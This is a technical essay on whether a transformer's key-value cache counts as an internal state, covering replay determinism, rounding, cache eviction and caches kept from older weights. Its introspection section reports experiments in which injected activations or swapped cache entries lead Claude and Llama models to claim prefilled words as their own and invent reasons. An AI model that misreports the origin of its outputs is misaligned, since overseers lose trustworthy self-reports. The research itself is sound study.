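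All of this is correct, but the cache could still be a state. The state of any deterministic system can be reconstructed from its starting point and a complete record of its inputs. A bank that lost a customer's balance could recalculate it from the ledger, but that wouldn't mean the account had never had a balance.

Transformers are unusual in that the software normally keeps the full record of a session. A Mamba model does not need a token again after reading it, so if nobody saved the text, deleting the model's state would destroy all trace of the past. A transformer session has two complete versions of the past, one as tokens and one as keys and values. It can continue from the tokens by rebuilding the cache, or from the cache and the latest token without the rest of the text. The cache is therefore dispensable as long as the text is available, but if the text were lost, the cache would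 be the model's only memory of it.

Oren and colleagues note that their argument applies equally to implementations that recompute the keys and values at every step instead of caching them. Such a model keeps only the text between steps, but it produces the same scores as a model with a cache, so its performance must fall just as much on longer inputs. The decline therefore can't be caused by the keys and values staying in memory for a long time.

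This reasoning depends on knowing how both versions work. Kalman warned that a system's responses to its inputs don't always reveal what is inside it, because many internal arrangements can produce the same responses. Some systems whose rules change over time have both a stable and an unstable arrangement that respond identically from rest. So one version of a machine could in principle contain a hidden strain that another lacks. Anyone with a transformer's software can inspect how it works, and the version without a cache has nowhere for strain to build up between steps except in the text.

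Xing and colleagues argue against treating the cache as only an accelerator. They condensed the stored values into one list of numbers per token and used the changes from token to token to estimate whether the model's answer was right. For Qwen2-7B on a set of mathematics problems, their best score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 84% of the time. An earlier method that needs the model's full internal activations reached 77%, although it did better than theirs with a Llama model on the same problems. The cache was much weaker as a general summary of a text's meaning, scoring 0.59 on one classification task, against 0.95 for a model built for that purpose.

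These results show that the cache contains useful information, which is consistent with both views. Someone who knew only the text could run the model on it again, get the same keys and values, and make the same estimate.

### Where the input begins

The same toy transformer fits either description, depending on what counts as its input. It outputs 5 when given "fast" after "Time flies" and 9 when given "fast" on its own. If the input is the next token, the same input produced two different outputs, so the machine must have been in two different states. If the input is the whole context, the two inputs were "Time flies fast" and "fast". The machine then applied one fixed function to both, the average of all the values in the context, and there is no hidden state to explain.

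Abelson and Sussman discuss the same puzzle in section 3.5.5 of their book, which the Source Academy publishes online. They write a program for bank withdrawals in two ways. The first version stores a balance and overwrites it after each withdrawal. If the account starts at $100 and the customer takes out $30 and then $20, the stored balance goes from 100 to 70 to 50. The second takes the opening balance and the series of withdrawals, and returns the series of balances 100, 70, 50. It never changes a stored value, and the same inputs always give the same result.

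A customer who types in the withdrawals one at a time could not tell the two programs apart, because both would seem to have a changing balance. Abelson and Sussman conclude that "it is the user's temporal existence that imposes state on the system". A lecture on the same material from MIT OpenCourseWare compares this to a piece of chalk, which one can describe as an object whose position changes or as an unchanging path through space and time.

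Someone watching a chatbot write its answer is in the customer's position. A developer who sends the entire conversation with every request is closer to the person who has the complete series of withdrawals. For the developer, the model is a fixed function from texts to scores, and the cache is a detail of how the provider computes that function.

Abelson and Sussman do not think the second description is always better. If Peter and Paul share a bank account, treating their withdrawals as one series requires someone to put them in order, which depends on what happened in real time. Within a single context, the tokens already have a definite order, so this problem doesn't arise. It returns when a model works with people and other software. Whether a search result arrives before or after the user's next message can affect everything that follows, and the fixed function doesn't determine which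 comes first.

Kalman's definition takes the inputs and outputs as given, so it does not settle whether the input is each token or the whole context. The better choice depends on the question. To estimate how much memory a server will need, it makes sense to treat each token as an input and the cache as a state that grows. To find out whether a long session has any effect apart from the text it leaves in the context, it is better to treat the whole context as the input. Such an effect would then appear as different scores for the same context, whereas with each token as an input it would be mixed up with the ordinary influence of earlier words.

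### The context as the state of a Markov chain

A third description treats the context itself as the state. A Markov chain moves randomly from one state to another, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In his lecture *State Construction and Subspace Identification*, the control theorist Jan Willems links this property to the idea of state as memory, in which the past gives no further information about the future once the present state is known.

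*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that any model that generates text token by token, with a limit on the length of its context, is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are the model's possible contexts. The paper's smallest example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context limit of three tokens. There are two contexts of length one, four of length two and eight of length three, so the chain has 14 states. From 01, the model can move only to 010 or 011. From 011, which is full, it drops the oldest token and moves to 110 or 111.

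They trained a small model on a 40-digit sequence of this kind and listed all its transition probabilities in a 14-by-14 table. The equivalent table for GPT-3 would have about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries.

Pakniyat proves the same equivalence. In this description, the system has no input after the prompt, because the tokens the model generates move it from one context to the next. If the model calls an outside tool, such as a search engine, generation stops until the result arrives. The software then adds the result to the context, and this outside input moves the system to a new state.

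Zekri and colleagues' Markov description assumes nothing about the network inside the model, so it would hold without attention or a cache. It also can't explain why a model does worse on longer texts, because a model that did better on them would still be a Markov chain, with different transition probabilities.

As long as the context is within its limit, it makes little difference whether we call the context or the cache the state, because both contain the same information. The model uses its weights to compute the cache from the context, and the first-layer entries in the cache are almost always enough to identify the tokens. The cache is less compact than the context, but it is ready for use.

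Once the context is full, the cache can depend on text that is no longer in it. When the chain moves from 011 to 110, it drops the first 0, and the next prediction depends only on 110. If the software only deletes the oldest row of the cache, the prediction can be different. In a network with several layers, the model computed the remaining rows while the first 0 was still present, and the upper layers may hold traces of it. The software has to recompute those rows to match the Markov chain. Otherwise the cache is no longer a function of the current context.

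Zekri and colleagues treat generation as a Markov chain and show that, over a very long run, the probability distribution over contexts eventually becomes the same whatever the prompt was. Their toy model took about 300 steps to reach that distribution at the usual temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and about 30 steps at double that temperature. The output can therefore lose all connection with the original request without any damage to the model, because the prompt has dropped out of the context and later sampling has erased its influence.

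Pakniyat considers a model that always picks the highest-scoring token. There are finitely many contexts, so the model must eventually return to an earlier one, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Pakniyat presents this as the explanation for repetitive loops. But the proof guarantees only that a repeat happens within as many steps as there are possible contexts, which is far more than any model will ever write. It can't explain why a loop starts within a few thousand tokens, as with Qwen3-8B's repeated remarks about needing a break.

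### What it means to accumulate

Oren and colleagues say that language models "accumulate token representations". This is accurate, but "accumulate" can suggest more than they show. Something can accumulate by growing, by keeping a record of what has happened, or by building up strain, meaning a change left by past work that makes the system worse at later work. These can occur separately. A bank balance reflects every past transaction, but it is a single number that doesn't show which transactions produced it. A ledger grows and keeps the record. A metal bar bent back and forth can weaken without getting bigger or showing when each bend took place.

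The cache grows by the same amount for every token. It also keeps an unusually complete record, since it normally identifies every token in order. Mamba-2's state has a fixed size and keeps a less complete record.

Strain is harder to find in the cache. The proof of prefix invariance shows that old entries do not deteriorate. The surplus detail that Oomerjee and colleagues describe is a better candidate, because it builds up with the text and may interfere with later reasoning. Length is another, because accuracy often falls as more entries compete for attention. But the harm from either depends on how the model searches the cache, whereas a weakened bar stays weak however it is used. When Bansal and colleagues retrained only the weights that produce queries, the model answered more questions correctly from the same keys and values.

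Strain also has to come from work the system has done, and a cache doesn't show whether the system did that work. A session that loads another session's keys and values has the same long cache, and the same difficulty retrieving information from it, without having processed any of those tokens itself.

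## What replaying the same context shows

One argument against calling the decline fatigue is that anyone can load a fresh copy of the model, give it the same long text and get the same failure, although the copy has only just started. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. A replay has the same weights and context as the original session, but it starts with an empty cache and has none of the original's earlier work or running time behind it.
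2. The replay does as badly as the original.
3. If the original had done badly because of something only it had, such as damage from earlier work, the replay would have done better.
4. The cause must therefore lie in what the two runs share, which is the weights, the context and whatever the model computes from them.

The premises do not imply that the session had no internal state that could have got worse. In addition, premise 2 is a factual claim that is often false when taken literally.

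### Replay with random sampling

A chatbot that gets the same question twice will usually word its answers differently, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describe this with two equations. If *P* stands for the model's probabilities and *D* for the rule that selects tokens, the output *Y* is a draw from a distribution:

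*Y* ~ *D*(*P*)

The random numbers come from a generator, and someone who also fixes its starting state *R* gets an ordinary function:

*Y* = *D*(*P*, *R*)

A transformer always gives the same output if the weights, context, selection rule, any random seed and the numerical details of the computation are the same. A simulation that uses random numbers is likewise repeatable if the programmer fixes the seed.

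Without a fixed seed, a replay reproduces the probabilities but not necessarily the answer. Suppose a model gets the gardening question right 40% of the time when it has the full history. A replay should also succeed 40% of the time, but we would learn almost nothing from comparing one original run with one replay. Even with 100 runs of each, the two success rates could easily differ by 7 points by chance.

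Agents are harder to replay because their context depends on the outside world. As Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing the seed does not keep a web page or a database from changing. An agent that repeats a search may get a different result, which changes its context from then on. A proper replay has to feed the recorded search results back in.

### Rounding and server load

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random choice, because the software then always takes the most probable token, but the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which a large Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,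 New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

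Thinking Machines Lab found that replaying the same context can give different results because the server may process it alongside a different set of requests. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. It might handle a sum over 1,000 cached tokens in one piece when the server is busy, but split it into four pieces of 250 when there are processors to spare. A popular explanation is that graphics chips (GPUs) do many additions at once and finish them in an unpredictable order, but the calculations that produce a token give exactly the same result each time the server runs them on the same set of requests.

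A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the rest of the batch. For attention, the lab fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so 1,000 tokens always make three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With batch-invariant versions of all the relevant calculations, the 1,000 completions were identical. So the variation had come from other people's requests in the same batch, not from anything the model had retained from earlier runs.

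A replay can also reproduce a model's accuracy quite closely without reproducing its text. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, at three levels of server load. With standard software and temperature 0, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33. Its accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so about as many answers must have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

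Long outputs are more sensitive. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 in 12 settings that differed in GPU type, GPU count and batch size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which writes out long chains of reasoning, gave differing outputs on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test when it used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits, the figure was 2.2%. On AIME 2024, a harder test of 30 problems, the standard deviation across settings in BF16 was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and 9,000 tokens for answer length.

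Rounding has this effect when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one setting. In another setting, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. A long chain of reasoning contains many such near-ties. After the first different choice, the model is continuing a different text.

A divergence is not in itself a decline in performance, though it could look like wear because its chance grows with every token the model writes. Yuan and colleagues also ran the AIME problems with random sampling and averaged 64 runs in each setting. The same model's average accuracy had a standard deviation across settings of only about 0.4 points in BF16 and about 0.7 with 32-bit numbers. Rounding had mostly changed which problems the model got right on a given run, and much of that effect cancelled out in the averages.

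### Cached and recomputed inference

Rounding can also affect the cache that a replay rebuilds. The original session processed its prompt in one pass and then generated its output one token at a time, whereas a replay can process everything in one pass. Xin and colleagues give the example of a request with 100 prompt tokens and 50 output tokens. Standard software groups the sums differently if it processes all 150 together, so the last digits of the two caches may differ.

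Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, tested whether such differences affect the output. They ran three small open models on GSM8K problems, once with a cache and once recomputing the whole text for every new token, on the same GPU. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two methods chose the same token every time, across 600 problems per model and 32 tokens per problem. This is good evidence that the cache affects the output only through rounding.

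They also measured the rounding error of the sums in 16-bit arithmetic, which averaged about 0.036% for sequences of both 16 and 128 tokens. If rounding were a strain that built up with length, we would expect the error to grow. But 128 tokens is very short for this purpose, since the declines in Chroma's tests involved contexts up to about a thousand times that length.

The paper's main claims about 16-bit arithmetic are much less convincing. It reports that the cached and recomputed versions produced different text in all 31,500 pairs of runs, and that the mean KL divergence between their probabilities was between 10.7 and 12.8 across the nine combinations of model and sampling method. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, a value of 10 means that the tokens one version favored were typically about 22,000 times less probable in the other. An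 error of 0.036% in the sums should not cause such a large difference.

The figures are also inconsistent. In the paper's comparison of 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic, the mean divergence for the same three models in 16-bit is only 0.11 to 0.12, about a hundred times smaller. This comparison covers 32 tokens per problem instead of 128, which could explain some of the gap. Another possible reason is that once two runs have chosen different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so their probabilities can be far apart without any further rounding. The two set-ups may also have differed in some other way. In one measurement, Mistral's internal vectors with and without the cache were almost unrelated by the end of the first layer, which would be strange if rounding were the only cause.

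Chodavarapu and Xu also found that the cached version was more accurate in eight of the nine combinations. But accuracy was below 7% in every combination, partly because they cut answers off at 128 tokens, so this is weak evidence on whether caching helps.

They conclude that 32-bit arithmetic is the only current fix, but Xin and colleagues got exact agreement in 16-bit arithmetic by fixing the order of the sums. For each of three models, the largest with 70 billion weights, they generated 512 answers to GSM8K problems using random sampling with a fixed seed. All 512 answers stayed bit-for-bit identical when they changed the batch or which part of the text was already in the cache. Feeding the finished answers back in and recomputing the probabilities also gave identical results. These texts were short, but the method should work the same way for long ones.

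Few services run deterministic inference. *LLM-42* (2026) describes it as largely confined to debugging and verification, probably because the available methods were slow. The software from *Detent* added between 4% and 17% to the time per token, so exact replay may become more common.

Premise 2 therefore needs rewording. With the same weights and context, a replay gives the same probabilities apart from rounding, and it gives exactly the same text if the software also fixes the seed and the order of the sums. That is enough for the conclusion in step 4. Leftovers from earlier sessions, hours of running and worn hardware are ruled out as causes of the decline, at least when the replay runs on a copy that has none of them. Of the possible causes, these would be the most similar to an employee's fatigue at the end of a long shift.

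### Why a successful replay does not rule out a state

Systems with an internal state also repeat themselves, so replaying the same context can't support the stronger conclusion that the session had no internal state that got worse. *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a 1956 textbook by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, describes a heavy iron frame with beads attached to it by springs. If someone pulls the beads to a certain position and lets go, they follow the same path every time. The book uses the frame as its typical example of a determinate machine, in which the present state and the circumstances fix the next state. The beads have a state, like Kalman's particles, and restarting them from the same position recreates the whole series of states.

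A recurrent network such as Mamba-2 would pass the same test, even though its record of the early text deteriorates. If it starts again from an empty state and reads the same text, it will lose the same details at the same points. TTT-E2E, which changes some of its weights as it reads, would also produce the same results again if the software first restored the original weights. A successful replay therefore doesn't rule out deterioration inside the system.

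The same goes for people. Suppose we could restore a marathon runner to exactly the physical condition they started in, then have them run the same course in the same weather. If the body is deterministic, they would slow down at the same mile. We wouldn't conclude that they hadn't been tired the first time, because the second race would have made them tired again.

Unlike a runner, who has to run the race again, a model can read the finished text without writing it again. This shows that the decline doesn't depend on the model having produced the text one token at a time. But the replay still processes every token, which rebuilds the same keys and values. If something about the cache causes the decline, the replay will rebuild that too.

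A successful replay does show that the context already contains everything about the past that affects the output. Ashby's discussion of memory helps explain why this is a fact about information and not about mechanism. He describes a calculator that prints 1 or 2 depending on how a tape is magnetised, which depends on whether someone closed a switch ten minutes earlier. An observer who can see the tape can predict the output from the machine's present condition, but one who can't has to refer to what happened ten minutes ago and will insist that the machine has a memory. Both are right about the system they can observe, so Ashby concludes that memory is partly a relation between a system and its observer.

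A transformer's context serves as a record that anyone can read. If a service also kept private notes about each user, replaying the visible conversation could produce a different output, and an outside observer would need earlier conversations to explain it. A replay that produces a different output can therefore reveal a hidden influence, though that may only be the server's load. A replay that produces the same output shows that no hidden record is needed to explain it, but the visible record may still have put the network in a worse condition while it was running.

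### Tests that could tell the difference

Replay gives the same result for all these systems, so telling them apart requires other tests. The table shows how each system should behave if its performance has changed over a long run.

| System | Replay from the original condition | New task after a reset | Pause with no new text | Removal of earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Same decline | No carry-over | No change | Recovers once the software rebuilds the cache |
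| Mamba-2 | Same decline | No carry-over if its state starts empty | No change | Recovers once the software recomputes its state |
| TTT-E2E | Same decline | Carry-over unless the software restores the weights | No change | Recovers fully only if the software also restores the weights |
| Tired person | Same decline | Still tired | Recovers at least partly | Still tired |

To test for carry-over after a reset, the experimenter gives the model a set of short questions, then a long session, then clears the context and cache and asks the same questions again. The experimenter also has to clear any files or saved notes, since an agent that reads them brings part of the old text back into its context. Lower accuracy the second time would mean that the session had a lasting effect outside the text. An ordinary transformer should show no such effect, and in Serval's reruns, error counts were identical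 when the model was unloaded between episodes.

Batch-invariant software would make this test much more sensitive. With standard software, a few changed answers mean little, because server load alone changed 33 answers in the GSM8K experiment. But if the software fixes the seed and the order of every sum, even one changed token would need an explanation.

**Idle time.** The experimenter stops in the middle of a long session, waits an hour and then continues with exactly the same tokens. People usually recover somewhat when they rest, but the entries in a transformer's cache do not change during a pause, so the wait should make no difference. If the service discards the cache during the wait and has to rebuild it, rounding may cause small changes, which the experimenter would have to allow for.

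The pause must not appear in the text. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) studies how agents respond to elapsed time, but it varies the time by changing the timestamps in the messages. This tests whether a model takes account of a date, and a model could respond to tomorrow's timestamp without any actual wait. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) points out that a model on standby can observe how many tokens the user sent but not how long the user took to write them. *ChronoState* (2026), however, supplies the elapsed time through a separate hidden channel, so a model of that kind could behave differently after a pause even if the visible text were the same. That would still be a response to an input, and an experimenter could check this by sending a false time.

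A null result would count against fatigue that goes away with rest, but not against wear that rest doesn't reverse, such as the weakening of a metal bar.

**Recovery when text is removed.** In this test, the experimenter deletes the irrelevant part of the context late in a session and asks the question again. If the decline depends only on the text, the model should do as well as a fresh copy given only the remaining text. A tired person, by contrast, would still be tired after someone took away a pile of papers, even if that made the next task easier.

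Some evidence of recovery already exists. Mistral did much better at mathematics when Du and colleagues had it copy out the evidence and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. This is a fairly good version of the test because the model had already processed the long text. But it both shortened the prompt and had the model restate the evidence. A stricter version would keep the original wording and delete only the filler.

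The software also has to rebuild the cache after the deletion, since the remaining rows may still carry information from the deleted text. Comparing a rebuilt cache with one that has only lost the deleted rows would be useful. If the model recovered only with the rebuilt cache, the difficulty that persisted with the old rows would lie in the cache entries rather than the remaining text.

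## When the text is the same and the cache is different

In an unmodified transformer, the weights and the text determine the cache, so two sessions with the same weights and text should behave alike, apart from rounding and random sampling. To test whether the cache has any influence of its own, an experimenter has to change the cached entries without changing any tokens. Researchers have done this to study whether models can report on their internal states. Engineers do something similar when they delete part of a cache to save memory or keep a cache from an older version of the model.

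### Changing the computation behind a fixed text

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested how Anthropic's Claude models tell their own words from words someone else put into their replies. Lindsey gave the model an everyday sentence and asked which word came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

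Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a list of numbers representing bread to the model's activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, while it processed the sentence. Lindsey got these numbers by recording the activations for a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. The text was the same as before, but Claude Opus 4.1 now said that it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey added the numbers only at the sentence's tokens, which later tokens can draw on only through keys and values, so the change in the answer must have come through the cache.

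Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairings of a sentence and a word, with several controls. In one, Lindsey injected a different word than the one in the reply, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In another, Lindsey injected the right word too late, while the model was processing the question about the accident, and this did not reduce the apologies in the same way. Lindsey also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to check that the injection hadn't overwritten it.

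The experiment covered nine Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Opus 4.1, and variants trained to refuse less. Apologies fell most in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many of the others showed a smaller effect. Lindsey gives the rates only in graphs. The comparison between models uses each one's best layer and injection strength, which makes the effect look larger than at a typical setting. The comparison also counts an answer as "intended" even if the model claimed the word and then retracted the claim, as Opus 4.1 did with "bread". Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable. In a separate test asking directly about injected thoughts, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named them only about 20% of the time.

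A later experiment edited the cache itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B an open request, such as to think of a food, and started its reply with "Haggis is". After answering, the model was asked whether someone else had written the beginning. In the five subject areas where it reliably noticed the prefill, it gave "prefilled" a probability of between 0.56 and 0.99. G. and Lindsey then replaced the cached keys and values of the request with those from a request to describe haggis, which had the same number of tokens. The probability fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth. It fell even when they made the swap after the model had finished its answer, just before it assessed it.

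G. and Lindsey interpret the swapped entries as a stored intention, which the model compares with what it wrote. A simpler explanation is that the entries encode a different question, a request about haggis, to which "Haggis is" would be a natural reply. Under both explanations, the model's report followed the cache, which held the request about haggis, rather than the text, which contained a request for any food.

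### Steering only the first turn

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) kept the injection and the question further apart. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While it processed a first message and a short fixed reply, they added a vector for one of nine concepts, such as love or programming, to layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector but kept the cache, added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes". The model wrote nothing while the vector was active, so it could not have inferred the injection from anything odd in its own writing.

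With the plain question, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.2% without an injection to 0.3% with one. When the first message included a document explaining how information passes through the cache, it rose from 0.8% to 39.9%. The tokens were identical with and without the injection, so the 39-point increase came from the cached entries.

This could happen if the vector simply made "yes" more likely, so Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked unrelated questions. Answers to obvious questions, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment, moved by less than 0.2 points. But answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions they moved more than the answer about the injection. Random noise of the same size as the vector had almost no effect on the answer about the injection.

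The cache also held information about which concept had been injected. Asked to pick the concept from a shuffled list, the model correctly identified programming 99.9% of the time and death 89% of the time, but never cats or bread. These figures come from the most favorable of 24 prompts and from predictions read at layer 62, because the last layers weakened the signal. Larger models responded differently to the same prompts. The explanatory document helped Qwen2.5-72B reach 88.6% accuracy at telling injected from normal trials, but it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

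Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, used prompts alone to push four open models towards a concept, and the models often reported an injection even though there was none. They may be detecting that something is unusual without distinguishing its source. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that detection in open models depends heavily on the prompt, though some detection remained under the paper's controls. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) swapped words in the text without editing the activations. Models that could locate an injection found the swapped word at most 11% of the time, so an injection is not just the equivalent of an odd word. The dispute has little bearing on whether the cache is a state. The cache counts as one if disturbing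 it changes the answer while the text stays the same, even if the disturbance is vague.

In a LessWrong post about their paper, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues conclude that the cache "functions as a persistent hidden state within a conversation". They add that a provider could recompute the cache instead of storing it, with no difference to the model. That is true of an ordinary session but not of the sessions in their experiment. Recomputing the cache from the text alone would remove the concept, and the software would have to add the same vector again at the same layers and tokens to keep it. The experiment shows that a cache can hold something the text lacks if someone puts it there, but it gives no reason to think this ever happens without intervention.

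### Deleted text that leaves traces

Long caches take up so much memory that serving software sometimes deletes, or evicts, entries. The remaining entries can still carry information from the text whose entries were deleted. Adding a second layer to the earlier toy transformer shows how.

Both layers attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, so each layer outputs an average at every position. The second layer stores the first layer's averages as its values. Let "Time" have the value 2, "Fruit" 8, "flies" 4 and "fast" 9. For "Time flies fast", the first layer outputs 2, (2 + 4)/2 = 3 and (2 + 4 + 9)/3 = 5, which the second layer stores. For "Fruit flies fast", the second layer stores 8, 6 and 7.

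Now the software deletes the first word's entries at both layers, which leaves both sessions with the text "flies fast". The next token has the value 8. In both sessions, the first layer outputs (4 + 9 + 8)/3 = 7, and the second layer averages this 7 with its two stored entries. The last row of the table shows a fresh session that was given only "flies fast".

| Session | First-layer entries | Second-layer entries | Output after the next token |
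|---|---|---|---|
| "Time" deleted | 4, 9 | 3, 5 | 5.00 |
| "Fruit" deleted | 4, 9 | 6, 7 | 6.67 |
| "flies fast" read afresh | 4, 9 | 4, 6.5 | 5.83 |

The three sessions have the same weights and the same remaining text, but they give three different outputs. The first-layer entries match because each depends only on its own token. The second-layer entries differ because the model computed them while the deleted word was still there.

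In this two-layer model, the trace disappears once "flies" and "fast" have gone too, because the new token's entries contain nothing from the deleted word. In a deeper model, higher layers can pass the trace on. If every layer keeps only the latest *w* tokens, a token can influence the output for up to *L*(*w* − 1) further tokens, where *L* is the number of layers. With 32 layers and a window of 4,096 tokens, this is about 131,000 tokens, although the influence may become negligible much sooner. The complete transcript, read again under the same rule, would therefore still be enough to rebuild the cache, but the text left in the window would not.

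Many systems use more complicated rules to choose what to delete. According to *MomentKV* (2026), some keep the first few tokens and the most recent ones, while others score the entries and remove the lowest, either once after the model processes the prompt or continuously as it generates text. In all of them, the attention that the deleted entries would have received goes to the remaining ones. Suppose that with the full cache, the kept entries would receive 70% of the attention and have an average value of 4, while the deleted ones would receive 30% and have an average value of 10. The full cache gives 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8, and the reduced one gives 4.

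*ForesightKV* (2026) points out that the retained entries affect both the next token's computation and later decisions about what to delete. The same token therefore gets different internal values depending on what the software deleted before it. If the software reads a finished text in one pass and then deletes half the entries, it has computed all of them with the full text available. If it deletes entries while the model is still writing, it computes later tokens without the deleted entries. Two caches can therefore cover the same surviving tokens of the same text and still differ, depending on when the deletions happened. A faithful replay would have to repeat every deletion at the same point.

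How much this reduces accuracy depends on the task. Oren and colleagues' models didn't need most of the cache to predict the next word of a book, perhaps because many entries get little attention. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B's attention on mathematical texts without deleting any entries. Within 4,096 tokens, most tokens in one representative head had dropped out of the group receiving 99% of the attention. The paper aims to improve long-context performance by deleting entries, which could plausibly work if they would otherwise dilute attention. *Back from the Future* (2026) deletes tokens that the model could have predicted from the text after them, assuming that this later text already contains their information.

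According to *IndexMem* (2026), heavy eviction also causes irreversible loss that accumulates over time, particularly in tasks such as summarisation, where useful information is spread over many tokens that each get little attention. To counter this, the method compresses the deleted entries into a fixed-size memory and uses it to correct the attention output. This memory is a part of the cache that resembles the state of a recurrent model.

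### Caches computed with older weights

The same text can also have a different cache if the weights change after the model has read it. This happens routinely in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program scores them and the trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Long answers take minutes to write, and waiting for the slowest one leaves expensive processors idle. To avoid this, *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) swaps in new weights in the middle of an answer and continues with the old cache. By the end of the answer, the cache holds entries from many versions of the model, with the earliest entries coming from the oldest weights.

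Piché and colleagues tested how much the outdated entries matter. They trained the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on mathematics problems and saved the weights after every step. They had the model write texts of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next saved weights about every 64 tokens, and compared its probabilities with those of the newest weights. At each of three points in training, the divergence was only slightly larger when they kept the old cache than when they recomputed it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes the same practice and reports that updating weights without pausing made generation up to four times faster with no loss of accuracy. *Motif 3* (2026) also reports keeping the old cache after each update.

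Larger changes to the weights do more harm. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly updated an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed model, and kept a cache from before the updates. The divergence was below 0.007 for the first four updates and had reached 3.75 after 32. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that require facts from several documents, the 32 updates raised the model's score from 7.07% to 16.36% when it reread the text with the new weights. With the old cache, it scored 7.01%, which cancelled the improvement but was barely below the starting score.

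An outdated cache does not necessarily hurt performance. Bansal and colleagues' query-only training improved the model's answers even though it left the cache outdated. Cao and colleagues explain that changing the queries in one layer alters what the layers above it would store if the model read the text again.

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) compared whole releases of commercial-scale open models. The new version had to look up one value in a long list of records, using either its own cache of the list or the old version's. The table gives its accuracy (%) on 192 questions at each length.

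| New version (old version) | Own cache, 512 tokens | Old cache, 512 tokens | Own cache, 32K | Old cache, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 (GLM-5.2) | 98.4 | 99.5 | 86.5 | 90.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (V4.1-Flash) | 100.0 | 99.0 | 97.9 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 (V4-Flash) | 95.3 | 99.0 | 25.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 (Qwen3-30B-A3B) | 87.5 | 80.2 | 55.2 | 13.0 |

Qwen lost 42 points at 32,000 tokens when it used the old cache, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 gained about six. The DeepSeek model's predecessor was much better at this task, scoring 55.7% at that length, so its cache may have been easier to search. For DeepSeek, the old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but made 13 right ones wrong.

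DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the version of the model before instruction training, usually repeated the question and scored 0% when it processed the list and the instructions itself. With the same text and weights but a cache from the instruction-trained version, it scored 91.1% on lists of 2,000 tokens. The cache had carried over the trained model's handling of the instructions as well as the records.

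Tao and colleagues also measured how far the old cache shifted the predictions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. Their divergence score rose from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32,000 on the look-up task, but stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 on ordinary web text. The mismatch can therefore grow with length, but only on some tasks. A larger mismatch does not in itself mean worse performance, since accuracy on the look-up task was higher with the old cache at every length.

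### Reasoning that leaves no text

Some experimental models, called latent-reasoning models, do part of their reasoning without writing it down. Such a model feeds its final vector back in for several steps before it writes anything, instead of picking a token at each step and reading that back in. Each of these steps adds keys and values to the cache without adding any text.

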